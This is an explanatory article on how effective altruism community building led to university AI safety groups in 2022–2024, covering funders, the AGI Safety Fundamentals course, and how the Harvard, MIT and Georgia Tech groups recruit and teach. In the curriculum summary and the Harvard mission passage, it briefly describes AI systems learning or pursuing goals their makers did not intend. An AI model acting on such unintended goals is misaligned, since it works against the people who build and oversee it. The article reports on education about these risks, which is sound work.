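# Effective altruism community building and its turn to AI safety groups, 2022–2024

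## What was effective altruism community building before 2022?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The name dates from 2011. People in EA compare the world's problems before choosing one to work on, usually by asking how large a problem is, how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and how little attention it gets. They call these broad problems "cause areas", and the main ones have long been global health and poverty, animal welfare, and risks of global catastrophe.

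AI risk fell under the last of these. Some early members came from organisations that already studied the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Others became concerned about AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, reducing the risk that AI ends human control over the future can be as high a priority as fighting malaria or factory farming, even when the danger is uncertain.

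Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "Timelines" are estimates of how many years remain before AI matches or exceeds people at most work. People with short timelines tend to prefer projects that produce results soon.

Community building means bringing people into effective altruism (EA) and keeping them involved through groups, courses, conferences and career advice. Before 2022, nearly all of it used the EA name and, at least nominally, served all EA causes.

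### The organisations and the money

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford in 2012. It began as an umbrella organisation for two existing projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. By 2020 CEA's own work was mostly supporting local groups, running conferences and maintaining an online forum. *CEA's 2020 annual review* (2020) reported about 250 active groups in 42 countries, up from 176 groups a year earlier, and said that CEA paid for the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers.

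CEA runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and supports the local organisers who run the regional EAGx conferences. Meetings matter more than talks at these events, and CEA judged the events largely by how many new people each attendee felt able to ask for a favour afterwards. At EA Global in London in October 2021, the roughly 900 in-person attendees reported about ten such connections each.

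City and national groups served people who had already left university. Effective Altruism UK (2021), the charity behind the London group, ran a website, a member directory, a chat workspace and small social events, and worked alongside groups for particular causes and professions. CEA also funded groups in countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands (*CEA update, Q1 2021*, 2021), but it was shifting its attention to students. It had chosen 17 "focus universities", and according to *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* (2021), 13 of them had at least one funded organiser, up from six the year before.

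Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up and largely fund. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), by Claire Zabel, the programme officer then in charge, puts the team's commitments at about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The team drew on Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, and its stated goal was to increase the number of people able to work on longtermist projects. Zabel noted in passing that the team sometimes had different motives for backing a project than the people running it. A student group could therefore focus on malaria nets and chicken welfare while its funder valued it chiefly for the few members who might go on to work on AI or pandemics.

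Supporters of the shared arrangement argued that it could do more for each cause than separate giving. *Cause profile*, an essay on the movement's introductory website, imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who favour different causes. Each thinks that a dollar spent on the EA community does 60 per cent as much for their cause as a dollar given to it directly, so each, acting alone, would give directly. But the community sends people to both causes, so if both donors fund it, each cause gains the equivalent of $1.20 in direct donations, rather than the $1 it would get if they gave separately. The essay also addresses the worry that a movement recommending its own growth is finding reasons to fund itself. In *Building effective altruism*, 80,000 Hours added that such a community can move to whichever problem later proves most pressing. But if it moved so far that it sent nearly everyone to Bob's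 cause, Alice would do better to give directly to her own.

### A student's route, about 2020–2021

Students might first encounter EA at a stall, through a friend or on a mailing list. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who ran the Stanford University group from 2019, found that students responded far more readily to offers of career planning and mentorship than to appeals for donations (*Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, 2021). He reasoned that students have little money and that most are already trying to decide what to do with their lives.

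The next step was an introductory fellowship, a discussion course. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* (2021) describes the usual format as weekly readings and discussion for six to ten weeks, in groups of three to ten. Brown Effective Altruism (2021) advertised a nine-week version at Brown University, in which four or five students and a facilitator would meet for 80 minutes a week, with a couple of hours of preparation each time. One widely copied version, the Arete Fellowship, began at Harvard in 2018. Vanderbilt University's student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, described a late-2019 session in which students compared charities working on malaria, meat substitutes, inequality and existential risks (including AI), then voted on where to send $200.

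AI usually had a fixed place in the syllabus. In the *Introductory Fellowship*, an eight-week course at Williams College, the group spent the first three weeks on comparing charities, global poverty and animals. Week four introduced existential risk, with pandemics as the example, and week five covered longtermism. By the time students reached AI in week six, they had already met the moral argument that makes it look important. Week seven covered criticisms, and week eight, on careers, asked students what they planned to do about these problems.

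These courses grew quickly. CEA estimated that about 970 people started one in one quarter of 2021, up from 184 in the same quarter of 2020. The pandemic helped, because Stanford and Oxford opened their online courses to anyone in the world. This led to EA Virtual Programs in 2021, which had 959 participants in the first half of that year.

Most participants went no further than the introductory course, and organisers knew it. Jeyapragasan first put 15 to 20 students in one room with free food every week, and one of them stayed on, mainly because of a friendship with an organiser. After he cut the groups to two to five students per organiser, five to ten participants would ask for more at the end of a round, and one to three a quarter became committed organisers. A University of Pennsylvania organiser who wanted to replace the course wrote in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*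 (2021) that its core purposes were to teach the basic ideas and to let organisers spot the most promising students. She thought eight weeks was too slow for the keenest students and proposed weekend retreats, where conversations could run late and lead people to change their plans. But she admitted that her own parents would be upset if she came back from a three-day retreat with a new career.

Retreats were already common for students who stayed involved. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he attended irregularly and had homework due on Mondays until 2019, when he took the place of another Stanford member who had dropped out of a CEA organisers' retreat. There he heard about CEA's grants for organisers, and he later held one. According to *CEA update Q2 2021* (2021), 40 university group leaders had registered for a similar retreat in the United States in August 2021.

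CEA registered 759 students for its online EA Student Summit in 2020 and brought in 193 "EA professionals" to speak or to meet them. Of the 192 people who answered the survey afterwards, 12 reported a major change of plan and 78 a minor one. That is a fair result for an online event, though people who enjoyed it were probably more likely to respond. One student had believed that AI policy required a doctorate in machine learning, but began to consider the field seriously after an adviser at the summit said that a master's degree was probably enough. Much of the movement's influence on careers seems to have come from small corrections like this.

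After the conference, a student could apply for a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours or take a second course on a single cause. The main course on AI was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the Cambridge EA group ran. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* lists weekly readings much more technical than anything in the introductory course, including a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power. The route ended in a research placement, a job at an EA organisation, or a grant to run a student group.

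In a 2026 essay in favour of this kind of work, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described two careers that show the whole sequence. Catherine found 80,000 Hours online before university, joined the Oxford group, and argued about AI risk with friends she made there who believed in it. Someone in the group told her to apply for a summer research fellowship. She then did a second fellowship, in AI governance, and applied to Open Philanthropy. Ryan, a physics doctoral student, helped to run the group at the University of Queensland, where his interest moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI. He took the first AGI Safety Fundamentals course, failed to get into two research institutes, joined the pilot of a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has helped to lead that programme since late 2022. Bergal chose people whose work she admires, so their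 histories are good evidence of how people followed this route but not of how often it led to such careers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical academic study, describes much the same path from the outside. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and ends up building language models at a technology company.

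### The multiplier argument

The reason for funding this work instead of malaria nets or AI research was what organisers called the multiplier effect. Jeyapragasan argued that a career lasts 80,000 hours, and that bringing someone into a high-impact career they would not otherwise have entered probably takes far fewer. Bergal compared spending a short time on direct work with spending it getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. The second option nearly doubles what one achieves in a lifetime.

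Suppose an organiser spends *h* hours on a student, and this raises by *p* the probability that the student will spend an 80,000-hour career on an important problem. If the two are equally able, the organiser uses *h* hours for an expected gain of *p* × 80,000 hours of work. Even if *p* is one per cent, the gain is 800 hours, which is more than any organiser spends on one student.

Bergal says the argument holds only if people can be persuaded, so that *p* is not close to zero, and only if the organiser's own direct work would not have been worth more than the work of the people recruited.

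The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was very confident in public about the first premise. In December 2021 it announced two-year posts for "Campus Specialists" at leading universities, with US starting salaries of $66,900 to $80,000 for people with no work experience. It expected the best specialists to help create about ten highly engaged graduates a year. If each graduate added $2 million of value annually over a 40-year career, the ten would have a present value of around $80 million at a 20 per cent discount rate. CEA said the true figure was several times lower because some of the ten would have found EA anyway, but its estimate was still tens of millions of dollars per specialist per year.

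CEA's own records from just before show much more modest results. For the 2020 review, its staff surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019, and sorted them by how much difference the group had probably made. They found 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate and three strong. One of the strong cases was a gifted technical student who went from a group retreat to workshops and 80,000 Hours coaching, and then to a research job at a longtermist organisation. CEA thought its later grants were better than these, and fewer members had answered than it hoped. Even so, three strong cases from ten grants is far fewer than ten graduates a year from one organiser. Open Philanthropy's surveys of people already in the field, in 2020 and 2023, were more encouraging. Nobody had a comparison group, and *p* remained largely a matter of judgement.

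The second premise is easiest to accept for undergraduates, who mostly have no direct work to give up and who know their own campus better than any outsider. Buck Shlegeris, who then helped to manage a fund for EA projects and was a senior figure at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the best way for a suitable student to spend their degree included at least a full year's worth of group organising. The comparison is closer for an experienced researcher. Zabel pointed out that good direct work also brings people in, because a new idea opens up questions for others to study and a new organisation creates jobs. She also thought many community builders knew too little about the causes they were recruiting for. There was also some risk that recruits would go on to become recruiters themselves. The Pennsylvania organiser observed that teaching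 the introductory course was the obvious next step for people who had completed it, and she wanted them to choose it deliberately rather than by default.

The multiplier argument applies equally to recruits with no interest in EA, provided they do useful work on the problem. Field building differs from community building in that it aims to increase the number and skill of people in one field, here AI safety, whether or not they care about EA. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, from 80,000 Hours, now lists many field-building institutions, including university AI safety groups, shared offices and conferences. Far fewer existed in 2021, when an EA group ran the best-known AI safety course. Zabel's update of March 2022 named university AI safety groups among the projects on which her team could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more.

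## Why did organisers begin to found AI-specific groups in 2022?

Students had already begun founding AI safety groups by March 2022, when Zabel named such groups as something her team would like to fund. The first groups were founded before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of EA's largest donors, went bankrupt. Neither event can therefore explain why organisers began to found them.

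| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | The Cambridge EA group tries out its AI safety course on people who lead local AI safety groups |
| October 2021 | Richard Ngo publishes an outline of the course |
| January–April 2022 | AI safety clubs start at Oxford and MIT; the Georgia Tech EA group runs the course for 33 people |
| Spring 2022 | Students found the Harvard AI Safety Team; Stanford's EA organisers split off an AI group |
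| 30 June 2022 | The Harvard team announces itself on the EA Forum |
| 21 September 2022 | Oxford's AI safety student group publishes the lessons of its first months |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2 December 2022 | The Harvard and MIT groups publish an update; Kuhan Jeyapragasan, formerly of the Stanford EA group, announces the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative |
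| March and May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign public statements on the dangers of AI |

The dates of the forum posts come from *Building the field of AI safety*, an EA Forum index of writing on the subject, and The Harvard Crimson confirms that the Harvard group dates from spring 2022. At least 16 university groups were running substantial AI safety activities by the end of June 2022, and about 30 were by November. Most of the year's growth therefore came before either of the November events could have had much effect.

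Only three of the groups counted in June had AI safety in their names. The rest were mostly EA groups that had added an AI course or reading group. Some AI-only groups already existed in 2021, when ten people who led local ones signed up for the Cambridge trial. But in 2022, students at leading universities began trying to attract beginners to AI safety without taking them through EA first.

### The argument over campus groups

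Early in 2022, many university organisers were considering refocusing their EA groups on AI safety. One organiser objected on the EA Forum that a community is a poor way to fill a small number of specialised jobs. Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic had recently drawn about a hundred applicants for every technical research post. If fewer than one member in a hundred could hope for such a job, a campus community devoted to AI safety would be hard to sustain, and most of the effort would be wasted. The organiser suggested that people who cared most about AI safety should stop organising groups and become recruiters, with a programme to get qualified people into AI safety jobs.

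The objector thought that so few applicants succeeded because most were underqualified, and that the companies would have hired more people if more had been good enough. The objector accepted in the comments that this was a reason to train people. But student clubs spend much of their time on other things, and the objector thought that the Cambridge course, a mentoring programme and workshops shared between universities could do most of the same work with far less of the organisers' time.

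A Georgia Tech organiser replied that the hundred-to-one figure was misleading because the advertisements had set hardly any firm requirements and so attracted many people with no real chance. The organiser thought it made more sense to compare AI safety jobs with other AI jobs. Those are also hard to get, the organiser said, yet university AI clubs do well. Another commenter warned that stricter requirements might put off some of the best candidates, and could immediately think of three leaders in the field who had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree.

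The Georgia Tech organiser did agree that an EA club should not go all in on AI safety and make members feel they ought to look for AI safety jobs. The organiser preferred a separate club, which Georgia Tech was already considering. Nobody in the exchange defended turning a general EA group into an AI group. They disagreed about whether a campus needed an AI safety club at all, or only someone to advertise a central course. In the end, the clubs adopted much of the objector's plan, since many of them taught the central course themselves.

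Stanford's organisers decided to start a separate club after about a year of adding AI events to their EA group. In *The Tree of Life*, a plan for the new group, Mukobi described what they had noticed. When they advertised an AI speaker by email, many students they had never met came to the Monday dinner. Some students interested in AI had heard of the introductory EA fellowship and decided not to apply. Committed members who became convinced that AI was the most pressing problem often lacked the skills to work on it. Others complained that the group seemed to be only about AI.

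With a separate group, students could learn about AI safety without joining EA, and Stanford EA could go back to comparing causes. Mukobi reasoned that AI safety work does not require an EA outlook and that many students who would be good at it would not take to EA. The plan was still to choose students with some altruism and sense of responsibility, because a student who learned how powerful AI might become could decide to help build it rather than work on safety.

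Michael Chen, a Georgia Tech organiser, published the fullest public case for the new groups on the same day as Harvard's announcement. Its title called them "a promising opportunity to reduce existential risk". Chen argued that the groups were fairly easy to start. At a minimum, a student could advertise the Cambridge group's online course to computer science students, which might take a couple of hours. Someone who had spent ten hours or more on the subject could run the course locally.

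His own group had found its participants mainly through the computing college's newsletter. The group gave a free copy of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* to anyone who filled in a one-minute form, and it accepted all but one applicant. About 30 of the 33 participants had no previous contact with the EA group, and about 15 said afterwards that they planned to work in AI safety.

Those numbers impressed other organisers, but they are weak evidence that EA outreach had failed. Georgia Tech's EA group was only one semester old when the course began, so it had barely had time to reach computer science students. The 15 may also have included people who already had such plans. The Stanford evidence is stronger because students there knew about an established EA course and had turned it down. MIT's organisers later saw a similar pattern on a larger scale. In 2022–23, their AI safety programmes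 received about five times as many applications as their EA programmes with similar publicity, though ChatGPT's release midway through that year may have contributed to the gap.

The claim that groups were easy to start also needs some qualification. Mukobi would not have recommended the full Stanford plan to a newer community that lacked an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. Most early clubs operated alongside an EA group.

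Leaving EA out of the name was at first a fairly minor marketing decision. According to the Georgia Tech case for the groups, "effective altruism" would not make an ordinary computer science student think of computers, but the choice of name did not matter much overall. It also recommended leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to appear more mainstream.

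### A course that students could run

AGI Safety Fundamentals grew out of problems with a paper-reading group, which was the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge in late 2020. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the basics. Dewi Erwan of the Cambridge EA group discussed this with Richard Ngo, who offered to put together a structured set of readings. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind, and was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI by the time of his podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022).

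The people who took the trial version in early 2021 were meant to teach later rounds. That summer the Cambridge group opened the course to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received roughly 260. The group accepted 168 people, and about 120 of them attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Lockdowns probably increased demand, but people in EA had also spent years telling others that AI risk was important while offering them few organised ways to learn about it.

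*AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* contains the version of the curriculum that students took to their campuses in 2022. An optional first week teaches the basics of machine learning. The next three weeks cover what AGI might be, how it might develop goals its makers did not intend, and how this could lead to catastrophe.

Much of this part rests on a distinction between two ways training can go wrong. The problem of outer alignment is that developers may reward the wrong behaviour, because it is hard to specify exactly what they want from a complicated task. The problem of inner alignment is that even if they choose the right reward, the system may learn to pursue something else that coincided with it in training.

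Weeks four to six cover possible remedies. Students read about training AI systems on human feedback, and about dividing a hard task into parts small enough for people to check. In another proposal, called debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Students also read about interpretability, the attempt to understand in detail how neural networks work. Week seven covers governance, and participants then have several weeks for their own project. Students more interested in policy could take the *AI Governance Course*, an 11-week programme of readings, discussions and a final project.

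A student could run the course without being an expert, because each week came with core readings, notes, exercises and discussion questions, and facilitators had a separate guide. The facilitator had to know the readings, keep four to six people talking for an hour and a half, and make sure they came back the following week. The Cambridge group also offered its materials and advice to anyone who wanted to run a local version.

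In the comments on Ngo's outline, the founder of RAISE, an earlier AI safety course that had failed, asked why Ngo's course was doing so much better. The founder had considered funding, time and senior staff, but found a simpler explanation in the Cambridge team's use of existing readings, where RAISE had tried to create its own. Ngo replied that he had not had time to write much new material, and that the format came from EA's other university programmes. The course at the centre of many AI safety clubs was therefore, in format, an EA introductory fellowship with a different reading list.

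The course is the most convincing of the practical causes. Ngo published its outline in October 2021, and nine university groups taught it in spring 2022. Still, some groups managed without it. Columbia's EA group wrote its own syllabus, and the EA group at Imperial College London met weekly to discuss AI safety papers.

Founders also needed a reason to care about AI safety, which a syllabus could not supply. Alexander Davies, who founded Harvard's group, told The Harvard Crimson that he had come across arguments about serious risks from AI while doing machine learning research. He wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested. At Stanford, the motive came from an EA group that had been turning its attention to AI since 2021. The course gave people like these a practical way to begin, and I doubt that nearly so many groups would have appeared within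 a year if every founder had needed to design their own course.

### Money and timelines

Money was plentiful in 2021 and 2022. Facilitators on the Cambridge course could earn $1,000 for two or three hours of work a week over eight weeks. In February 2022 FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues opened the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By July the fund had given $290,000 to AI Safety Camp, a programme for students and early-career researchers, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page. That was nearly half of the $600,000 in grants listed on the page.

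An early 2022 proposal for AI safety clubs suggested paying students to take a semester off to run them. It also suggested large teams of organisers and stipends for research fellowships, in case the first idea seemed "too under-ambitious".

Funding cannot explain why organisers chose AI, because the funders of AI groups were just as willing to pay for ordinary EA groups. A first reading group cost very little beyond food and books. Funding made more difference to how fast the groups could grow. By mid-2022, graduates working full-time were helping the Oxford and Cambridge groups. At Stanford, Mukobi expected a normal grant from an EA fund to easily cover a term's costs, including pay for organisers.

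The effect of shorter timelines is harder to assess, because people's expectations changed gradually. The first week of the Cambridge course included a summary of a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI had been about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, after Google and OpenAI had presented much more capable models that spring. By then the clubs at Oxford, MIT, Harvard and Stanford already existed.

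The founders did not rely on very short timelines when they argued for the groups. The Georgia Tech case put the danger "within the coming decades or later this century". Mukobi expected the field to have room for more people in four years, when new undergraduates would be graduating. First-year students would be rather poor recruits if AGI were only three or four years away. Growing concern about AI within EA very probably helped start the groups, since it made AI look more urgent than other causes. The sharp revisions to timelines in 2022 could only have added to a change already under way.

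### ChatGPT and the FTX collapse

ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Students could now read about the Cambridge course's central worry in a newspaper. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had become more active as public concern grew, and that it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 more students in its introductory programme.

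The publicity also weakened an old objection to the course, which was that teaching students about AGI might inspire them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Once ChatGPT had put AGI in the news, one more course could add little to the attention it was getting.

New projects appeared well beyond the first universities. This spread began before ChatGPT's release, with a Canadian community announcing itself in August 2022. The EA Forum index also includes a hackathon in Chile in May 2023, a Dutch coordination forum that November and the launch of AI Safety Bulgaria in March 2024. By June 2023, an organiser who strongly favoured student groups was wondering whether publicity had made them less useful, because more students would hear about AI risk anyway.

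FTX failed in little more than a week. In early November 2022, doubts about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, led customers to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them, because Alameda had taken billions of dollars of customers' money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. EA had lost one of its two largest sources of money. Some organisations that had received FTX grants faced demands to return them, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much stricter its grantmaking had to be.

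The loss of funding from FTX's collapse should have slowed the growth of AI safety groups, which drew on the same funders as EA groups. The collapse could have helped them only by damaging EA's reputation and making a separate name more attractive. Organisers were giving this as a reason by mid-2023, but the effect on students seems to have been modest. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, only about 20 per cent of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX. One organiser who had worked with groups at several leading universities found that most students saw the crash as a story about cryptocurrency. The damage probably mattered more to organisers, who had to choose a name for their next project.

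## How does a university AI safety group work?

A university AI safety group usually runs an introductory reading course each semester, then tries to move the keenest participants into research or policy work. Harvard's and MIT's groups are useful examples because their organisers recorded their work, including their mistakes, from the first year. Both groups have also had much more money than most, so a new group cannot copy everything they do.

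### Two groups and their parent organisation

Harvard's group began in spring 2022 with a weekly dinner and some reading. It followed a semester of campus outreach about existential risk, which included reading groups, dinners and free copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject. The founders then individually emailed students they already knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), they credit the earlier outreach for much of their success. A student who starts a group without such contacts will probably have a slower start.

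Members met for two hours on Mondays. They ate, spent about half the meeting silently reading research papers, and then discussed what they had read. To join, a student only had to be considering a career in the field. After three months the group had more than 15 active members.

In autumn 2022 the organisers expanded a single reading group of Harvard and MIT students into two large organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), more than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them nearly full-time. By March 2023 the Harvard group, now called the AI Safety Student Team, had 35 members and about 50 more students in its course.

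In December 2022 Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Alexander Davies, founder of the Harvard group, and two others announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a separate organisation to support local students who wanted careers in AI safety. It worked with both groups, planned a winter bootcamp and advertised full-time jobs for directors and operations staff. It is now the parent organisation of both groups.

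Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this work. In January 2023, it made two grants totalling $284,629 for machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and a student research programme, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* on Longterm Wiki, a database that copies the funder's records. It later gave $151,678 to lease an office for the Harvard group. In November 2023, it recommended $550,000 for teaching and outreach to Harvard students, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. A month later, Good Ventures recorded another $612,470 for the MIT group's running costs and office.

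The largest grant, $1,170,000 in October 2024, covered the operating costs of both groups. Open Philanthropy also lists $387,741 for outreach and teaching, and $78,000 for a workshop for university group organisers. These grants total about $3.2 million. By comparison, a new group that joins the Pathfinder Fellowship, the main source of support since 2025, gets $500 at first and more once its organisers have drafted a budget.

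The 2022 organisers thought having an office made a real difference. Harvard's members worked, ate and held nearly all their meetings in one place, where newcomers met experienced people. MIT's group moved between classrooms and lost far more of its participants. The organisers blamed this partly on the lack of an office, though the MIT courses had also started later in the term and fewer friends had joined together.

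### What organisers believed in 2024

By 2024 there were about 70 university AI safety groups. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online to compare experiences. They considered writing a joint guide but worried that people would adopt each other's opinions, so they asked each group to write its own account first. Organisers from seven universities did so. In August, about 15 organisers at a workshop voted on 21 claims, most of them from those accounts, and discussed eight. Thirteen groups took part in at least one stage.

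| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants should do the readings during the session | 9 | 2 |
| Groups should accept under half of applicants to the introductory course | 9 | 2 |
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risk explicitly | 9 | 0.5 |
| Groups should choose participants for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even introductory courses should include practical work, such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
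| Groups should teach machine learning in a few long sessions, not short weekly ones | 6 | 2 |
| Research projects are a good next step after the course | 7 | 5 |

These are the opinions of a few experienced organisers, who called their conclusions rough early guesses. Nobody had measured whether groups that followed a practice did better than groups that did not. Some of the votes look sounder than others in light of what groups have since reported.

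### Advertising and selection

A group begins the semester by advertising. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT organisers posted to the mailing lists and course pages of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends directly. They presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem and secondarily as a way to do good, because they wanted students with different motives to feel welcome.

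Yixiong and Parv found, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, that Georgia Tech's group got the best return on its outreach from mailing lists for particular degrees, followed by campus screens and word of mouth. The founders of the University of British Columbia's group hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, but more than 50 people joined their programmes in the first academic year, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. The founders could not tell how much they had changed anyone's career.

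Organisers have become more open about catastrophic risk. In 2022 the founders of Harvard's group deliberately filled their website with research and said little about existential risk. Two years later organisers voted almost unanimously to mention catastrophic risk in advertising. They also voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy". That vote is hard to interpret because the claim covered both honesty and tone. Most of them probably wanted to mention the danger without dwelling on how bad they thought things might get.

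The leading groups now openly name catastrophic risks from AI. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* describes the group as a club for "people worried about human extinction due to AI". *Our Mission*, from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, says that AI could help people to make biological weapons or could pursue goals of its own. Students may also be more receptive to these concerns than they used to be. In a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, 40 per cent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, the Harvard group's director and deputy director ran the survey, and students who already cared about AI may have been more likely to answer.

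The group then selects participants. More than 230 people applied to the first large Harvard and MIT course, and about 130 enrolled. The organisers who voted in 2024 to accept fewer than half of applicants thought that selective groups had better discussions, provided enough people applied. They also favoured an application that took at least 15 minutes, to discourage people who would soon drop out.

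A low acceptance rate may show only that a group is short of facilitators. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's group accepted about 58 of 150 applicants to its technical course and about 22 of 94 to its policy course. In the spring, when fewer people applied, it accepted more than three-quarters of applicants to each course. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, the organisers regretted the autumn rejections and said they had lacked room for several excellent applicants. They did not trust themselves to pick the right people, so they advised other groups to run more courses when good students apply.

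Organisers voted 9 to 3 against putting talent first in the case of a highly motivated student with no experience of computer science or machine learning. Most would have admitted the student. Some groups nonetheless require applicants to be in at least their third year and to have taken a machine learning class. MIT's group encourages people with machine learning experience to apply but does not require it.

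### The reading course

Organisers in 2024 thought the best length for the course was about seven weeks, though they were unsure. The syllabus usually comes from the Cambridge course, AGI Safety Fundamentals.

In 2022, the Harvard and MIT organisers stopped setting the course reading as homework and gave participants time to read during the meeting, with dinner and printed copies. Participants understood the material better and the discussions improved, but the course grew from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, nearly doubling the meeting time. The organisers also tested the readings. If a section that met early in the week got little out of an article, they replaced it before the other sections met, and they sometimes gave sections different readings to compare.

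Most leading groups now have participants do the reading during meetings. Georgia Tech's organisers set homework in 2025–26, found that many people skipped it, and are now considering longer sessions with time to read. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team used both formats in summer 2025. Its *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* offered two-hour meetings in person with no homework, or one-hour meetings online with about an hour of reading beforehand. At the University of Buenos Aires, by contrast, organisers found that most participants did the reading at home but almost nobody did the exercises.

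Many students leave before the end. About 60 of the 130 people who enrolled at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022 were still attending in early December. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, technical groups ended with about half the people they had started with, and policy groups with about 85 per cent. The Georgia Tech organisers now recommend starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people to finish with five or six.

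The Harvard and MIT organisers thought they had lost people in 2022 by taking too long to reach the technical material. Many participants named interpretability as their favourite topic, but it came in weeks seven and eight, so the organisers planned to move it forward. Georgia Tech's organisers are instead now reducing the technical detail and saying more about why AI safety matters. The Harvard and MIT evidence is weaker than Georgia Tech's, because only people who had stayed for seven weeks could choose interpretability as their favourite, and those who had left may have wanted something else.

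The course matters most for recruitment. Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90 per cent of Georgia Tech's organisers and engaged members had taken it, but that fewer than 20 per cent of participants became engaged members.

### After the course

Students who want to continue can usually apply for membership. Harvard's organisers expect applicants to have finished one of the introductory courses. According to the AI Safety Student Team's *AISST Membership Application*, members get weekly discussions of research and policy, private talks by researchers and 24-hour key access to the office. Limiting some events to members gives people a reason to commit, and the organisers at the 2024 workshop all favoured it.

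They also all wanted socials every week or two. At Harvard, newcomers could meet more experienced people at a weekly social in the office. Georgia Tech's organisers have since become less keen on general socials, after a mixer with another student club produced no results, and prefer individual conversations. Its leaders have about four a week with new people. Parv, who co-wrote the 2024–25 account, joined this way. Yixiong met him at a dinner and made him an organiser within a week. He later took a research fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

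The Harvard and MIT groups hold a weekend retreat for students once a semester. The first two, in 2022, had 85 attendees in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said they had become much more likely to work on AI safety.

edwardf8 (2026), in *Are we cooked?*, gives a participant's view of a later one. The author, a Carnegie Mellon student, arrived in March 2026 sceptical of AI companies and convinced that students should not drop out because of short timelines. On Friday an Anthropic employee asked everyone to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various conditions. On Saturday the student talked to people from ten in the morning until five the next morning, and on the Sunday bus home was still arguing about timelines and whether to go into academia.

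The student went home still planning to attend graduate school and still favouring regulation, but much more willing to believe that AI might soon automate research. The student felt oddly alone for a few days afterwards, and learned that others who attended such workshops had felt the same. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the University of Pennsylvania organiser's case for retreats.

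The next stage is technical training. CBAI holds bootcamps outside term, and the current one, CAMBRIA, uses the ARENA course, which teaches students to build and study modern AI models. The goal, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, is to be able to reproduce machine learning papers in code. Students need only Python and basic linear algebra to start.

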